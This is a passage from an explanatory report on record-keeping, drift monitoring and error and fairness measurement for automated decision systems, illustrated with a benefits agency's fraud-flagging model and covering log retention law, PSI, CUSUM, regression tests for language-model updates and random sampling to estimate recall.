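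The difference between the ten-year and six-month retention periods can leave an investigator with a description of the system but no record of what it did. If the agency deleted its logs after six months, the entries for 3 March would be gone in early September. An auditor who arrived in December could read the technical documentation for model 4.2 but couldn't check how it had scored claim 20417. The ten-year period runs from the system's launch, so an agency could still be using the system when the provider's duty to keep the documentation ends.

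Authorities can demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control.

California's retention rule is stricter. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced that, from 1 October 2025, employment records, including automated-decision data, must be kept for at least four years. The previous period was two years, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). The rule also covers systems that only help a person decide, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter.

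The data to keep includes the system's inputs and outputs, as well as data used to develop or customise the system for a particular employer. Employers also have a reason to keep their test results, because the quality and recency of their bias testing, their response to the results, or a lack of testing can count as evidence in a discrimination claim.

But California's rule covers records that an employer creates or receives. Unlike Article 12, it doesn't require the software to generate a log. An employer could keep every file for four years and still not know which version of a model rejected an applicant, if the software never recorded it.

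Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final-draft stage, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. Smith explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so that providers who follow it can benefit from a presumption that they comply. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue entry for the European edition of the logging standard, gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before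 the logging duties start for the listed uses in December 2027.

### Privacy, storage and divided records

A full decision record contains detailed personal information. The record for claim 20417, for example, includes earnings, an accusation of dishonesty and the claimant's defence. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leaked, and that police or surveillance agencies might want them. They recommend access controls, encryption and a log of who has viewed the data.

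Chappidi and colleagues point out that organisations may be tempted to collect a wide range of data at first and narrow the scope later. This can conflict with data protection principles that require organisations to collect only the data they need, use it for a specific purpose and delete it when that purpose ends.

Deleting records can make a system harder to check. In a legal case cited by Chappidi and colleagues, police in South Wales deleted the images of people their face recognition system didn't recognise. This protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it deleted the records of everyone it didn't flag. It could keep the full records until the time for appeals and legal claims had passed, and then keep only the fields it needs for statistics, without names or case numbers. A rare combination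 of facts might still identify someone.

Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain, so the agency can store personal data elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the data without disturbing the chain. The agency should add a random secret value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data. Otherwise, someone could guess likely earnings figures, hash each guess and look for a match.

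Storage is a bigger problem for some systems than for others. If each benefit claim needs 5 megabytes, including scanned documents, 10,000 claims a month will take up 2.4 terabytes over four years, which is manageable. An employer that uses software to analyse 10,000 recorded job interviews of 500 megabytes each will need 5 terabytes for the recordings alone. Chappidi and colleagues note that some mobile apps can generate gigabytes of audit data in minutes, and that logging can slow down systems that have to respond immediately.

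Records are also hard to assemble when a supplier runs the software. The supplier may hold the model version, threshold and score for a claim, while the agency holds the official's reasons, the letter and the appeal. Unless both use the same case number, it may be impossible to match their records. They may also keep records for different periods, and the AI Act requires each to keep only the logs it controls.

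The amended Act requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This doesn't cover the agency's own contract with the provider, so before buying the system, the agency should negotiate access to logs and what happens to them when the contract ends. Data Protection Report similarly advises Californian employers to cover data retention or return in their contracts. Cobbe and colleagues describe an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because a third party owned the system and the law protected its intellectual property.

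### How record-keeping changes the work

Records can also change the behaviour they are supposed to document. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture", in which organisations rearrange their work to produce the records an overseer wants, with effects the overseer may not intend. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 account of how organisations reorganise activities so that computers can track them.

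Agre's account has five phases. At the benefits agency, for example, analysts first break a review into units, such as opening a file and choosing an outcome. They define how these units can fit together, and managers make officials work that way. Software then records each step, and the agency studies the records and adjusts the procedure. If the resulting form offers four reasons for stopping a payment, an official whose real reason isn't among them will choose the nearest one, and the record will be wrong even though the official followed the instructions.

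To look for such effects, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online research platform, and selected those who reported relevant experience. Of those surveyed, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 47% said it kept manual records. The most common purpose, cited by 74%, was to monitor or improve the system's performance. Only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance.

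Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some described colleagues who had become more careful. But 23 respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. An auditor who saw only the current data would have found nothing wrong, but a tamper-evident log of every edit would have exposed the changes.

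The survey can't establish how common such evasion is in benefits agencies or banks. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, they reported on their own organisations and could report only the evasion they knew about, and the systems included logistics and purchasing software as well as tools for decisions about people. Still, the findings are a good reason to assume that staff can influence records.

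Using the same records to judge employees is the clearest source of trouble, and 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. If the benefits agency rewarded officials for thorough reviews and measured thoroughness by how long a file stayed open, officials could leave files open while they did something else. The record for claim 20417 might then show a review of 20 minutes instead of four, even though the decision was no better. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for worker surveillance, and regular checks that the recorded categories describe the work properly. The agency could check its categories by comparing a sample of recorded reasons with the evidence in the files and asking the officials what they had done.

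## Detecting changes in inputs, outputs and software

The agency couldn't count the model's flag on claim 20417 as right or wrong until the final result arrived 45 days later. Lenders may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, organisations can monitor the data that goes into the system, the scores and flags that come out, and the software itself, all of which they can see immediately.

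### What is visible without the right answers

Inputs change when, for example, students go from 10% of claimants to 20%. Outputs change when the model's scores or flags follow a new pattern. The relation between inputs and correct answers changes when claims with the same input data as earlier ones now have a different correct answer.

Suppose a new rule lets claimants earn €200 a month without declaring it. Many claims with a small gap between declared and payroll earnings used to be incorrect and are now correct. Claimants fill in the form as before, so the model receives the same inputs, gives the same scores and still flags 500 claims a month. But only 120 of those flags are now right, down from 200, so precision has fallen from 40% to 24%.

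No check on inputs and outputs could reveal this fall. The model calculates each score from the inputs alone, so the pattern of scores depends only on the inputs and the software. The right answers can change while the inputs, the software and therefore the scores stay the same.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud detection dataset. In every monitoring period, a combination of indicators detected the input changes that Solozobov introduced, but it missed a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the inputs stayed the same. This failure is unsurprising given the reasoning above, but it matters because fraudsters try to look like ordinary customers.

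A change in the share of claims that are incorrect is easier to notice, but also easy to misread. The clearer claim form described earlier would cut the agency's flags to about 405 a month, and a manager might welcome the fall without realising that precision had dropped too.

The agency should monitor individual inputs as well as outputs, because changes in the inputs can cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender where one change raises applicants' estimated risk and another lowers it. The average stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

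The same shift in the data can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, or because the software failed to match users to their listening history and filled in zeros. In the first case more subscribers will probably leave, while in the second their behaviour hasn't changed.

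Checks on each case can catch some of these data faults before they affect a decision. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends confirming that a scan is of the right type and shows the right part of the body before a radiology model analyses it. The benefits agency could similarly hold back claims with missing payroll earnings and track the share of claims it holds back.

### The population stability index

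Lenders commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases are spread across bands in a reference period and now. The agency would calculate it as follows:

1. Divide the quantity into bands, such as ranges of earnings or, in the simplest case, "flagged" and "not flagged".
2. Find the share of cases in each band in the reference period (*qⱼ*) and in the current period (*pⱼ*).
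3. For each band, multiply the difference between the shares by the natural logarithm of their ratio.
4. Add up the results: PSI = Σ (*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) × ln(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*).

If the shares are identical, the PSI is zero. Suppose the agency's flags rise from 5% to 7.5% of 10,000 monthly claims.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | Difference | Logarithm of ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
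| Flagged | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.405 | 0.0101 |
| Not flagged | 0.950 | 0.925 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 0.0007 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.0108 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. Some users set the upper threshold at 0.2, as does *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI. The agency's PSI of about 0.011 is far below all of these thresholds, yet the model now puts 250 more people a month under investigation. The PSI would reach 0.1 only if the flags rose to about 1,390 a month, nearly three times their old level.

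The fixed cut-offs also don't adjust for how many cases the agency has. If it had only 100 claims a month, divided into ten equal bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 in more than one month in three. With 10,000 claims in two bands, chance would push it above even 0.0004 in only about 5% of months.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find a cut-off that suits the data. A computer draws many random samples from the reference shares, each the size of the current one, and calculates the PSI of each. The value that only 5% of the samples exceed becomes the cut-off. The PSI becomes infinite if a band is empty in only one of the two periods, so analysts usually have to merge small bands.

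### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. To compare the share of flags in two months, the agency can calculate

*z* = (*p₂* − *p₁*) / √[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)]

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of claims, and *p̄* is the share of flags in both months together. The bottom half of the formula is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the difference. Here *z* is 7.3, while chance alone produces a value beyond 2 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

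If the agency knows from long experience that the normal rate is 5%, it only has to allow for chance variation in the current month's rate. The standard error is then √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, and the rise is over 11 standard errors.

For quantities without a convenient formula, the agency can use a permutation test. To compare average declared earnings in March and April, it would:

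1. calculate the difference between the two averages;
2. pool the claims, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes;
3. calculate the difference between the new groups, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times;
4. count how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

That proportion is the p-value. A small one means that chance is a poor explanation.

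With enough data, however, these tests detect differences too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a lender relying on it would declare the population unstable.

They propose using an effect size instead, which doesn't grow with the number of cases. They calculate |*p* − *q*| / √[*q*(1 − *q*)] for each band, then average the results using the reference shares as weights. The average is 0.01 for the customers' sex and 0.115 for the agency's flags. They suggest an alarm level of 0.1, so the rise in the agency's flags would trigger an alarm, but the trivial change in the customers' sex would not.

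None of these measures reflects how a flag affects a claimant. If precision stayed at 40%, 150 of the 250 extra flags each month would be wrong. The agency should therefore decide how many extra investigations would justify a response, and use the test to check whether a rise of that size could be due to chance.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots an indicator over time with limits around its normal level. The software guide *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)* sets the default limits for a proportion three standard errors above and below the central line. At the agency, that means 5% plus or minus 0.65 percentage points, or 435 to 565 flags a month. A month with 750 flags would be far outside the limits, and so would the month with 405.

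A slow rise can stay within the limits for a long time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, recommends it mainly for gradual shifts. The version for detecting a rise, as given in the manual for the statistics program JMP, is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *k*)

where *zₜ* is this month's deviation in standard errors, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k* is normally half the size of the shift the user wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The chart signals a change when *S* exceeds a chosen level *h*.

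Suppose the agency wants to detect a rise of one standard error, or about 22 flags, and sets *k* at 0.5 and *h* at 4.

| Month | Flags | Deviation *z* | CUSUM *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 531 | 1.42 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 527 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 540 | 1.84 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 536 | 1.65 | 4.20 (alarm) |

Every month is well inside the control limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm in month 5. To detect falls as well, the agency would run a second sum in the opposite direction. The ISO standard *Control charts* (2021) covers CUSUM methods for measurements and counts.

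The limits here are calculated as if flags vary only by chance. If flags usually reach 600 in September because students claim then, the agency will get a false alarm most years unless it compares each September with earlier ones.

### False alarms and continuous checking

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the agency tests 20 independent indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it runs these tests monthly, it should expect about 12 false alarms a year, and staff may begin to ignore alarms.

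The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of indicators and test each at the 0.25% level. This keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a real change must be larger for the agency to notice it. Using fewer indicators, each with a clear link to a harm, eases the trade-off.

Checking one indicator repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one, and an agency that checks daily will almost certainly get one within the year. Sequential methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the agency checks.

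*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains one such method as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The software compares each new case with reference cases and gives it a p-value, roughly the share of reference cases that are more unusual than the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

In a simple version, the bettor starts with €1 and multiplies the total by 1.5 − *p* after each case. An unusual case with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the total by 1.4, and an ordinary one with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the bettor can't expect to make money. Nine cases in a row with a p-value of 0.1 would turn €1 into more than €20.

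If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches *c* times its starting value is at most 1/*c*. With an alarm at 20 times the starting value, the agency can check after every claim for years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To keep the same 5% limit across 20 indicators combined, it could set each alarm at 400 times the starting value. With a higher alarm level, the agency takes longer to detect a real change.

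A monitor can raise a statistically correct alarm about a harmless change. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts to see more young adults. The model already handles such patients well, so nobody needs to act. The researchers' method adjusts for mild input changes like this one and raises an alarm for more serious ones. It can also detect a new infection that is especially severe in children, but only once it has the patients' actual outcomes.

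Other recent methods are also designed to ignore harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) looks for disagreement between models instead of changes in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only when performance appears to have fallen too far below its normal level, and limits the chance of a false alarm. This is closer to what a deployer needs than a test for any change.

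### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Some methods estimate accuracy before the correct answers are known. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) groups many of these methods into families, such as those that use the model's confidence and those that use agreement between models. Each method relies on an assumption that current inputs and outputs can't fully confirm.

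| Method | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Averages the model's own probabilities | Of the claims scored 0.40, 40% are still incorrect |
| Agreement | Measures how often several models give the same answer | Models that agree are usually right, and don't share the same mistake |
| Importance weighting | Gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones | The relation between recorded inputs and truth hasn't changed |
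| Optimal transport | Matches current cases with old ones and carries over the old answers | The recorded inputs have changed, but the right answers haven't |

The confidence method is the easiest to use. If the 500 flagged claims have an average score of 0.40, the agency would expect 200 of them to be incorrect. But after the €200 earnings rule, the scores would stay the same, and the method would still estimate precision at 40% when the real figure was 24%. Solozobov warns that such estimates are typically too optimistic after the relation between inputs and truth changes, which is when the organisation most needs them.

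Importance weighting can adjust the precision estimate for a change in the mix of claimants. Suppose that in the old test, 80% of flags were for employees, with 45% precision, and 20% were for self-employed people, with 20% precision. This gives the overall precision of 40%. If half the flags are now for self-employed people, the new estimate is 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 20%, or 32.5%. This estimate will be wrong if precision within either group has also changed.

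Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and introduced a change in users' behaviour, a data fault, or both. They compared each method's estimate with the model's actual F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The table gives the average error over 30 trials.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
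|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the change it assumes. Otherwise, it did worse than simply assuming that performance had stayed the same.

Leest and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas by reproducing the known data faults in old cases with known answers, then reweighting those cases to match the current population. This was usually the most accurate method in tests on several datasets. For example, when data was missing from the subscriber model, the average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting alone. But the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, gave the method full information about them, whereas in a real system someone would first have to find the faults.

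Even with that advantage, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8 of a 12-week simulation, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. A company that relied on the estimate would not have learned of the problem until the real outcomes became available 37 days later.

Another approach uses a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the deployed model's predictions with those of a general-purpose model, then estimates performance from how closely the deployed model's output matches the combined predictions. The paper reports substantially better estimates than earlier methods across various datasets. The method should help when the deployed model has biases that the second model doesn't share. It wouldn't reveal the effect of the €200 rule unless the second model accounted for that rule.

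These estimates can help an agency decide where to look first, but they depend too much on their assumptions to verify that the system still works.

### Testing after software updates

Software changes are easier to test because the agency can hold the inputs constant. It keeps a fixed set of cases with known answers and runs them again after every update. This regression test should cover the whole system, including data preparation and the decision threshold.

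The agency should compare the old and new versions' results case by case. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test claims right and the new one gets 955, the new version might have corrected 30 errors and introduced 25 new ones. If most of the new errors affect single parents, the agency may reasonably reject the update even though overall accuracy has improved.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for organisations that use another company's language model. The deployer writes down what the model must do, such as produce a valid data file every time, and groups its tests by the type of harm a failure could cause. Each group has its own pass mark, and a failure in any group blocks the update until someone reviews it.

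They tried the approach with 25 prompts on seven versions of Anthropic's language model Claude. Database and login tasks stayed stable, while tasks that required a particular data format often broke between versions. One version wrote a database function that passed every test, then failed one of them the next day. They suggest that the supplier changed the model without announcing it, but random variation could also explain a single failure, and they ran each prompt only three to five times.

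How many runs are enough remains an open question, but the agency can calculate a minimum for a given fault. If a medical certificate is missing from one run in 20, as in the earlier example, five runs have only a 23% chance of revealing the fault, and it takes 59 to reach a 95% chance. The agency can't run every file 59 times, so it should use repeated runs mainly to check for the omissions that would do the most harm.

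### Changes the supplier doesn't announce

A deployer can run a regression test after an update only if it knows about the update. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes in 189 language-model services from 10 providers. They sent each service the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply.

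They also asked for the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over time. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers, but none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

They had no independent record of the real changes, so they set a strict alarm level to avoid false positives. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. The method would cost about $0.14 a year per service at 2025 prices, but it needs probabilities that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case where a user sees only the answers.

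This kind of monitoring can detect a change but can't show whether the change matters. Because it takes few resources, a deployer can use it to trigger the full regression test.

Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests at random, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of including no affected requests.

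Anthropic's tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and committing to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

In 2026, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the company's coding products, including an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A benefits agency should therefore give its officials an easy way to report poor summaries, and look for patterns in the reports even when its own tests pass.

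### What an alarm should trigger

The agency should decide how it will respond to alarms before the first one occurs, while nobody is under pressure to explain it away. The following plan is an example.

| Alarm | First check | Action in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without payroll earnings rise from 1% to 8% | Did the latest payroll file load correctly? | Hold flags that depend on payroll data |
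| Monthly flags rise from 500 to 750 | Did the threshold, the software or the mix of claimants change? | Require a second official to approve each stopped payment |
| An update fails its regression test | Which cases changed, and whom do they affect? | Keep the old version |
| A supplier's model appears to have changed | Does it still pass the full regression test? | Have officials read the original files until it does |

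One named person should be responsible for each alarm and have the authority to suspend the system. If a payroll file is faulty, the agency can use the batch number in its decision records to find and reconsider the affected decisions.

The right repair depends on the cause. A new mix of claimants may call for retraining, while a broken data feed needs fixing at the source. Retraining the model on faulty data could build the fault into the new version.

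The largest data fault isn't always the most urgent to repair. In one week of the subscriber simulation by Leest and colleagues, a fault removed profile data from a substantial share of cases, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. Even an obvious repair needs a regression test, because later in the simulation, updating old activity data would have slightly lowered the F1 score.

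Before it closes an alarm about flags or scores, the agency should have officials establish the right answers for a sample of recent claims. It should also do this on a regular schedule, even without an alarm, because a change like the €200 earnings rule wouldn't trigger one.

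## Measuring errors and unequal treatment in live decisions

The agency eventually learns from ordinary casework which of its 500 monthly flags were right, but it learns almost nothing about the other 9,500 claims because nobody investigates them. It therefore can't work out the model's error rates from its case files alone, however carefully it keeps them.

### Why ordinary results mislead

Early results can be unrepresentative. Suppose an agency flags 500 claims, and a month later it has closed 200 of the cases and found that 120 of those claims, or 60%, were incorrect. Many of these cases closed quickly because the claimant admitted a mistake. The other 300 claimants dispute the flag and send in evidence, and only 80 of their claims turn out to be incorrect. The final precision is therefore 200 of 500, or 40%. The agency should group results by the month of the flag and wait until nearly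 all of that month's cases have closed before calculating precision.

Waiting doesn't reveal the right answer for claims that nobody checks. An organisation's own decisions often determine which right answers it learns. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The benefits agency follows up only the claims it flags. A lender has the reverse problem, because it sees which approved borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

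Recall is the share of all incorrect claims that the model flags, so it depends on how many incorrect claims are among the 9,500. Three very different models could produce the same investigation files:

| Incorrect claims flagged | Incorrect claims missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| 200 | 133 | 40% | 60% |
| 200 | 800 | 40% | 20% |

The number of successful appeals is not a reliable measure of how many decisions were wrong. In the earlier example, officials stopped 240 payments each month, 60 of them wrongly. If 20 of those 60 people appeal and 15 win, successful appeals will account for only 6% of the stopped payments, although 25% were stopped wrongly. The other 45 people may have missed the deadline, misunderstood the letter or lacked the evidence. A rise in appeals is still a useful warning, but appeals don't reveal overpayments the agency failed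 to notice, because nobody appeals against those.

### Checking a random sample

To estimate recall, the agency can pick unflagged claims at random and have officials establish the right answer for each. With a sample of 1,000, the calculation goes like this:

1. Officials find about 14 incorrect claims, or 1.4%.
2. The standard error is √(0.014 × 0.986 / 1,000), or 0.37 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 2.1%.
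3. Across 9,500 unflagged claims, that means between about 64 and 202 missed cases.
4. The model correctly flagged 200 claims, so its recall is between 200/402 and 200/264, or about 50% to 76%.

This is a wide range for 1,000 investigations. The agency would need about four times as many investigations to halve the uncertainty in the share of missed cases. Combining a year of monthly samples would narrow the range for recall to about 57% to 64%, but a yearly average could hide a recent fall in recall.

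The agency can find more errors for the same effort by checking more of the claims that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 1,500 unflagged claims are in this band and contain 90 of the 133 missed cases. Officials check 500 claims in the band and 500 of the other 8,000, and find about 30 incorrect claims in the band and 3 elsewhere. Each error found in the band stands for three, and each error found elsewhere stands for 16. If the agency ignored these weights and applied the sample's 3.3% error rate to all 9,500 claims, it would estimate over 300 missed cases, more than twice the true number.

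Officials also need to define an error in the same way for every comparison. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives an example from Universal Credit. In 2024-25, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found errors in 20% of the claims it targeted for review and in 24% of a random sample checked for its national statistics. The random exercise counted any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews looked for larger ones, so these figures do not show that DWP would have done better to choose claims at random. DWP could make a fairer comparison by applying the same minimum to both sets of results.

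DWP already does random sampling on a large scale. In 2025-26, 91% of its benefit spending was subject to sampling, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The samples show how much DWP overpays (8.5% of Universal Credit spending, for example), but not what a particular model missed. To measure a model's recall from these samples, DWP would have to look up the score the model gave each sampled claim.

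### The cost and ethics of random checks

In the example, random checks raise the number of investigations from 500 to 1,500 a month. About 986 of the people checked at random have correct claims, more than three times as many as the model wrongly flags. Investigating people without any reason to suspect them needs a good justification, especially if officials can demand bank statements or visit homes.

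The best justification for checking claimants at random is that the agency has no other reliable way to learn which people its model misses. Random selection also spreads the burden across all claimants instead of placing it repeatedly on the same groups, as a biased model does. The agency can make the checks much less intrusive by starting with records it already holds, contacting claimants only when necessary, and continuing to pay them during the check.

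It can also correct any underpayments it finds, so some people benefit from being checked. A fraud model isn't designed to find underpayments caused by claimants' own errors, such as not reporting a change in their circumstances. The National Audit Office reports that claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in 2025-26 because of such errors.

However, a lighter check will miss some errors. If officials who only read the file found 10 of the 14 incorrect claims, the agency would estimate recall at 68% instead of 60%. The agency could investigate a small part of the sample more thoroughly to estimate how many errors the lighter check misses.

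For a lender, the equivalent is to approve some applicants it would normally refuse. Some of them will default, which harms them as well as the lender. Small loans to applicants just below the cut-off would limit the damage, but the lender would learn nothing about applicants much further below it.

### False positive rates and a competing measure

A group's false positive rate is the share of its correct claims that the model wrongly flags. For all claimants in the example, it is 300 out of 9,667, or 3.1%. The agency can estimate this rate fairly well without random checks, unlike recall, because nearly all unflagged claims are correct. If it treated all 9,500 unflagged claims as correct, the rate would be 300 out of 9,800, which is still 3.1%.

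Another measure of fairness is equal precision, which means that a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the claimant belongs to. The two measures can conflict, as they did in Amsterdam's Smart Check. If a model has the same recall (60%) and the same false positive rate in two groups, but incorrect claims are more common in group A, then a flag is more likely to be right in group A.

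| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 250 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 147 | 152 |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 51% | 28% |

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *b* is the share of claims that are incorrect, then

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

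When *r* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, precision must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives. The agency could raise the threshold for group B until its flags were as reliable as group A's, but then honest people in group A would face a higher risk of a wrong flag than honest people in group B. Separate thresholds may also be unlawful.

The false positive rate seems the better main indicator for a benefits agency, because it measures the risk that someone who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. Low precision in one group is still worth investigating, since it may mean the model relies on weak evidence about those people.

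Both measures depend on correct answers that are equally reliable for each group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, trained a program on its past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background, so agreement with the selectors would have been a poor measure of its accuracy.

### How long a difference takes to show

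Suppose a group's false positive rate is 1.5 times the expected 3.1%, or about 4.65%. If the group makes up 10% of claimants, it has about 967 correct claims a month. The agency would expect to wrongly flag 30 of these but flags 45. The standard error of the count is √(967 × 0.031 × 0.969), or about 5.4, so the excess is 2.8 standard errors. With one month of data, a test at the 5% level would detect the problem about three months in four.

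A group with 1% of claimants has only about 97 correct claims a month. It would get 4 or 5 wrong flags a month instead of 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency would need about ten months to collect as many claims as the larger group provides in one, and by then the model would have wrongly flagged about 15 extra people.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equal treatment when the group is small. If the model wrongly flags 3 of 97 people, the 95% confidence interval for the group's false positive rate is roughly 1% to 9%, and the agency should report that interval with the finding. Combinations of traits, such as disabled women over 55, produce even smaller groups, and reading the individual files may then be more useful than waiting for enough data for a statistical comparison.

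### Missing data on protected traits

The agency can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. Many organisations don't record traits such as ethnicity or religion, or ask about them in optional questions.

Missing answers to the question about ethnicity can hide a large difference in error rates between groups. In the group with 967 correct claims, suppose half of the 45 wrongly flagged people answer the question, but 80% of the other 922 do. The agency would see about 22 wrong flags among 760 people, a false positive rate of about 3%. That looks normal, although the true rate is 4.65%.

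Some organisations use a proxy instead, such as ethnicity guessed from a person's name and postcode. Suppose 70% of the people the agency assigns to the group belong to it, and the rest are wrongly flagged at the normal rate of 3.1%. The measured rate would be about 4.2%, so the group would appear to be wrongly flagged 1.35 times as often as normal instead of the true 1.5 times. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the flags. If the model relies on postcode, the proxy could exaggerate the difference or hide it.

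A model can also use proxies without anyone intending it to. Removing ethnicity from its inputs doesn't prevent unequal treatment if other inputs are related to ethnicity. If the agency doesn't collect ethnicity data for testing either, it won't detect this unequal treatment.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, is meant to make such tests easier. Its new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, allows some organisations to use "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. Under the GDPR, these categories include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Organisations therefore don't need Article 4a to compare men with women or older people with younger ones.

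Providers of high-risk systems can use this data only when strictly necessary, and they must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people have it.
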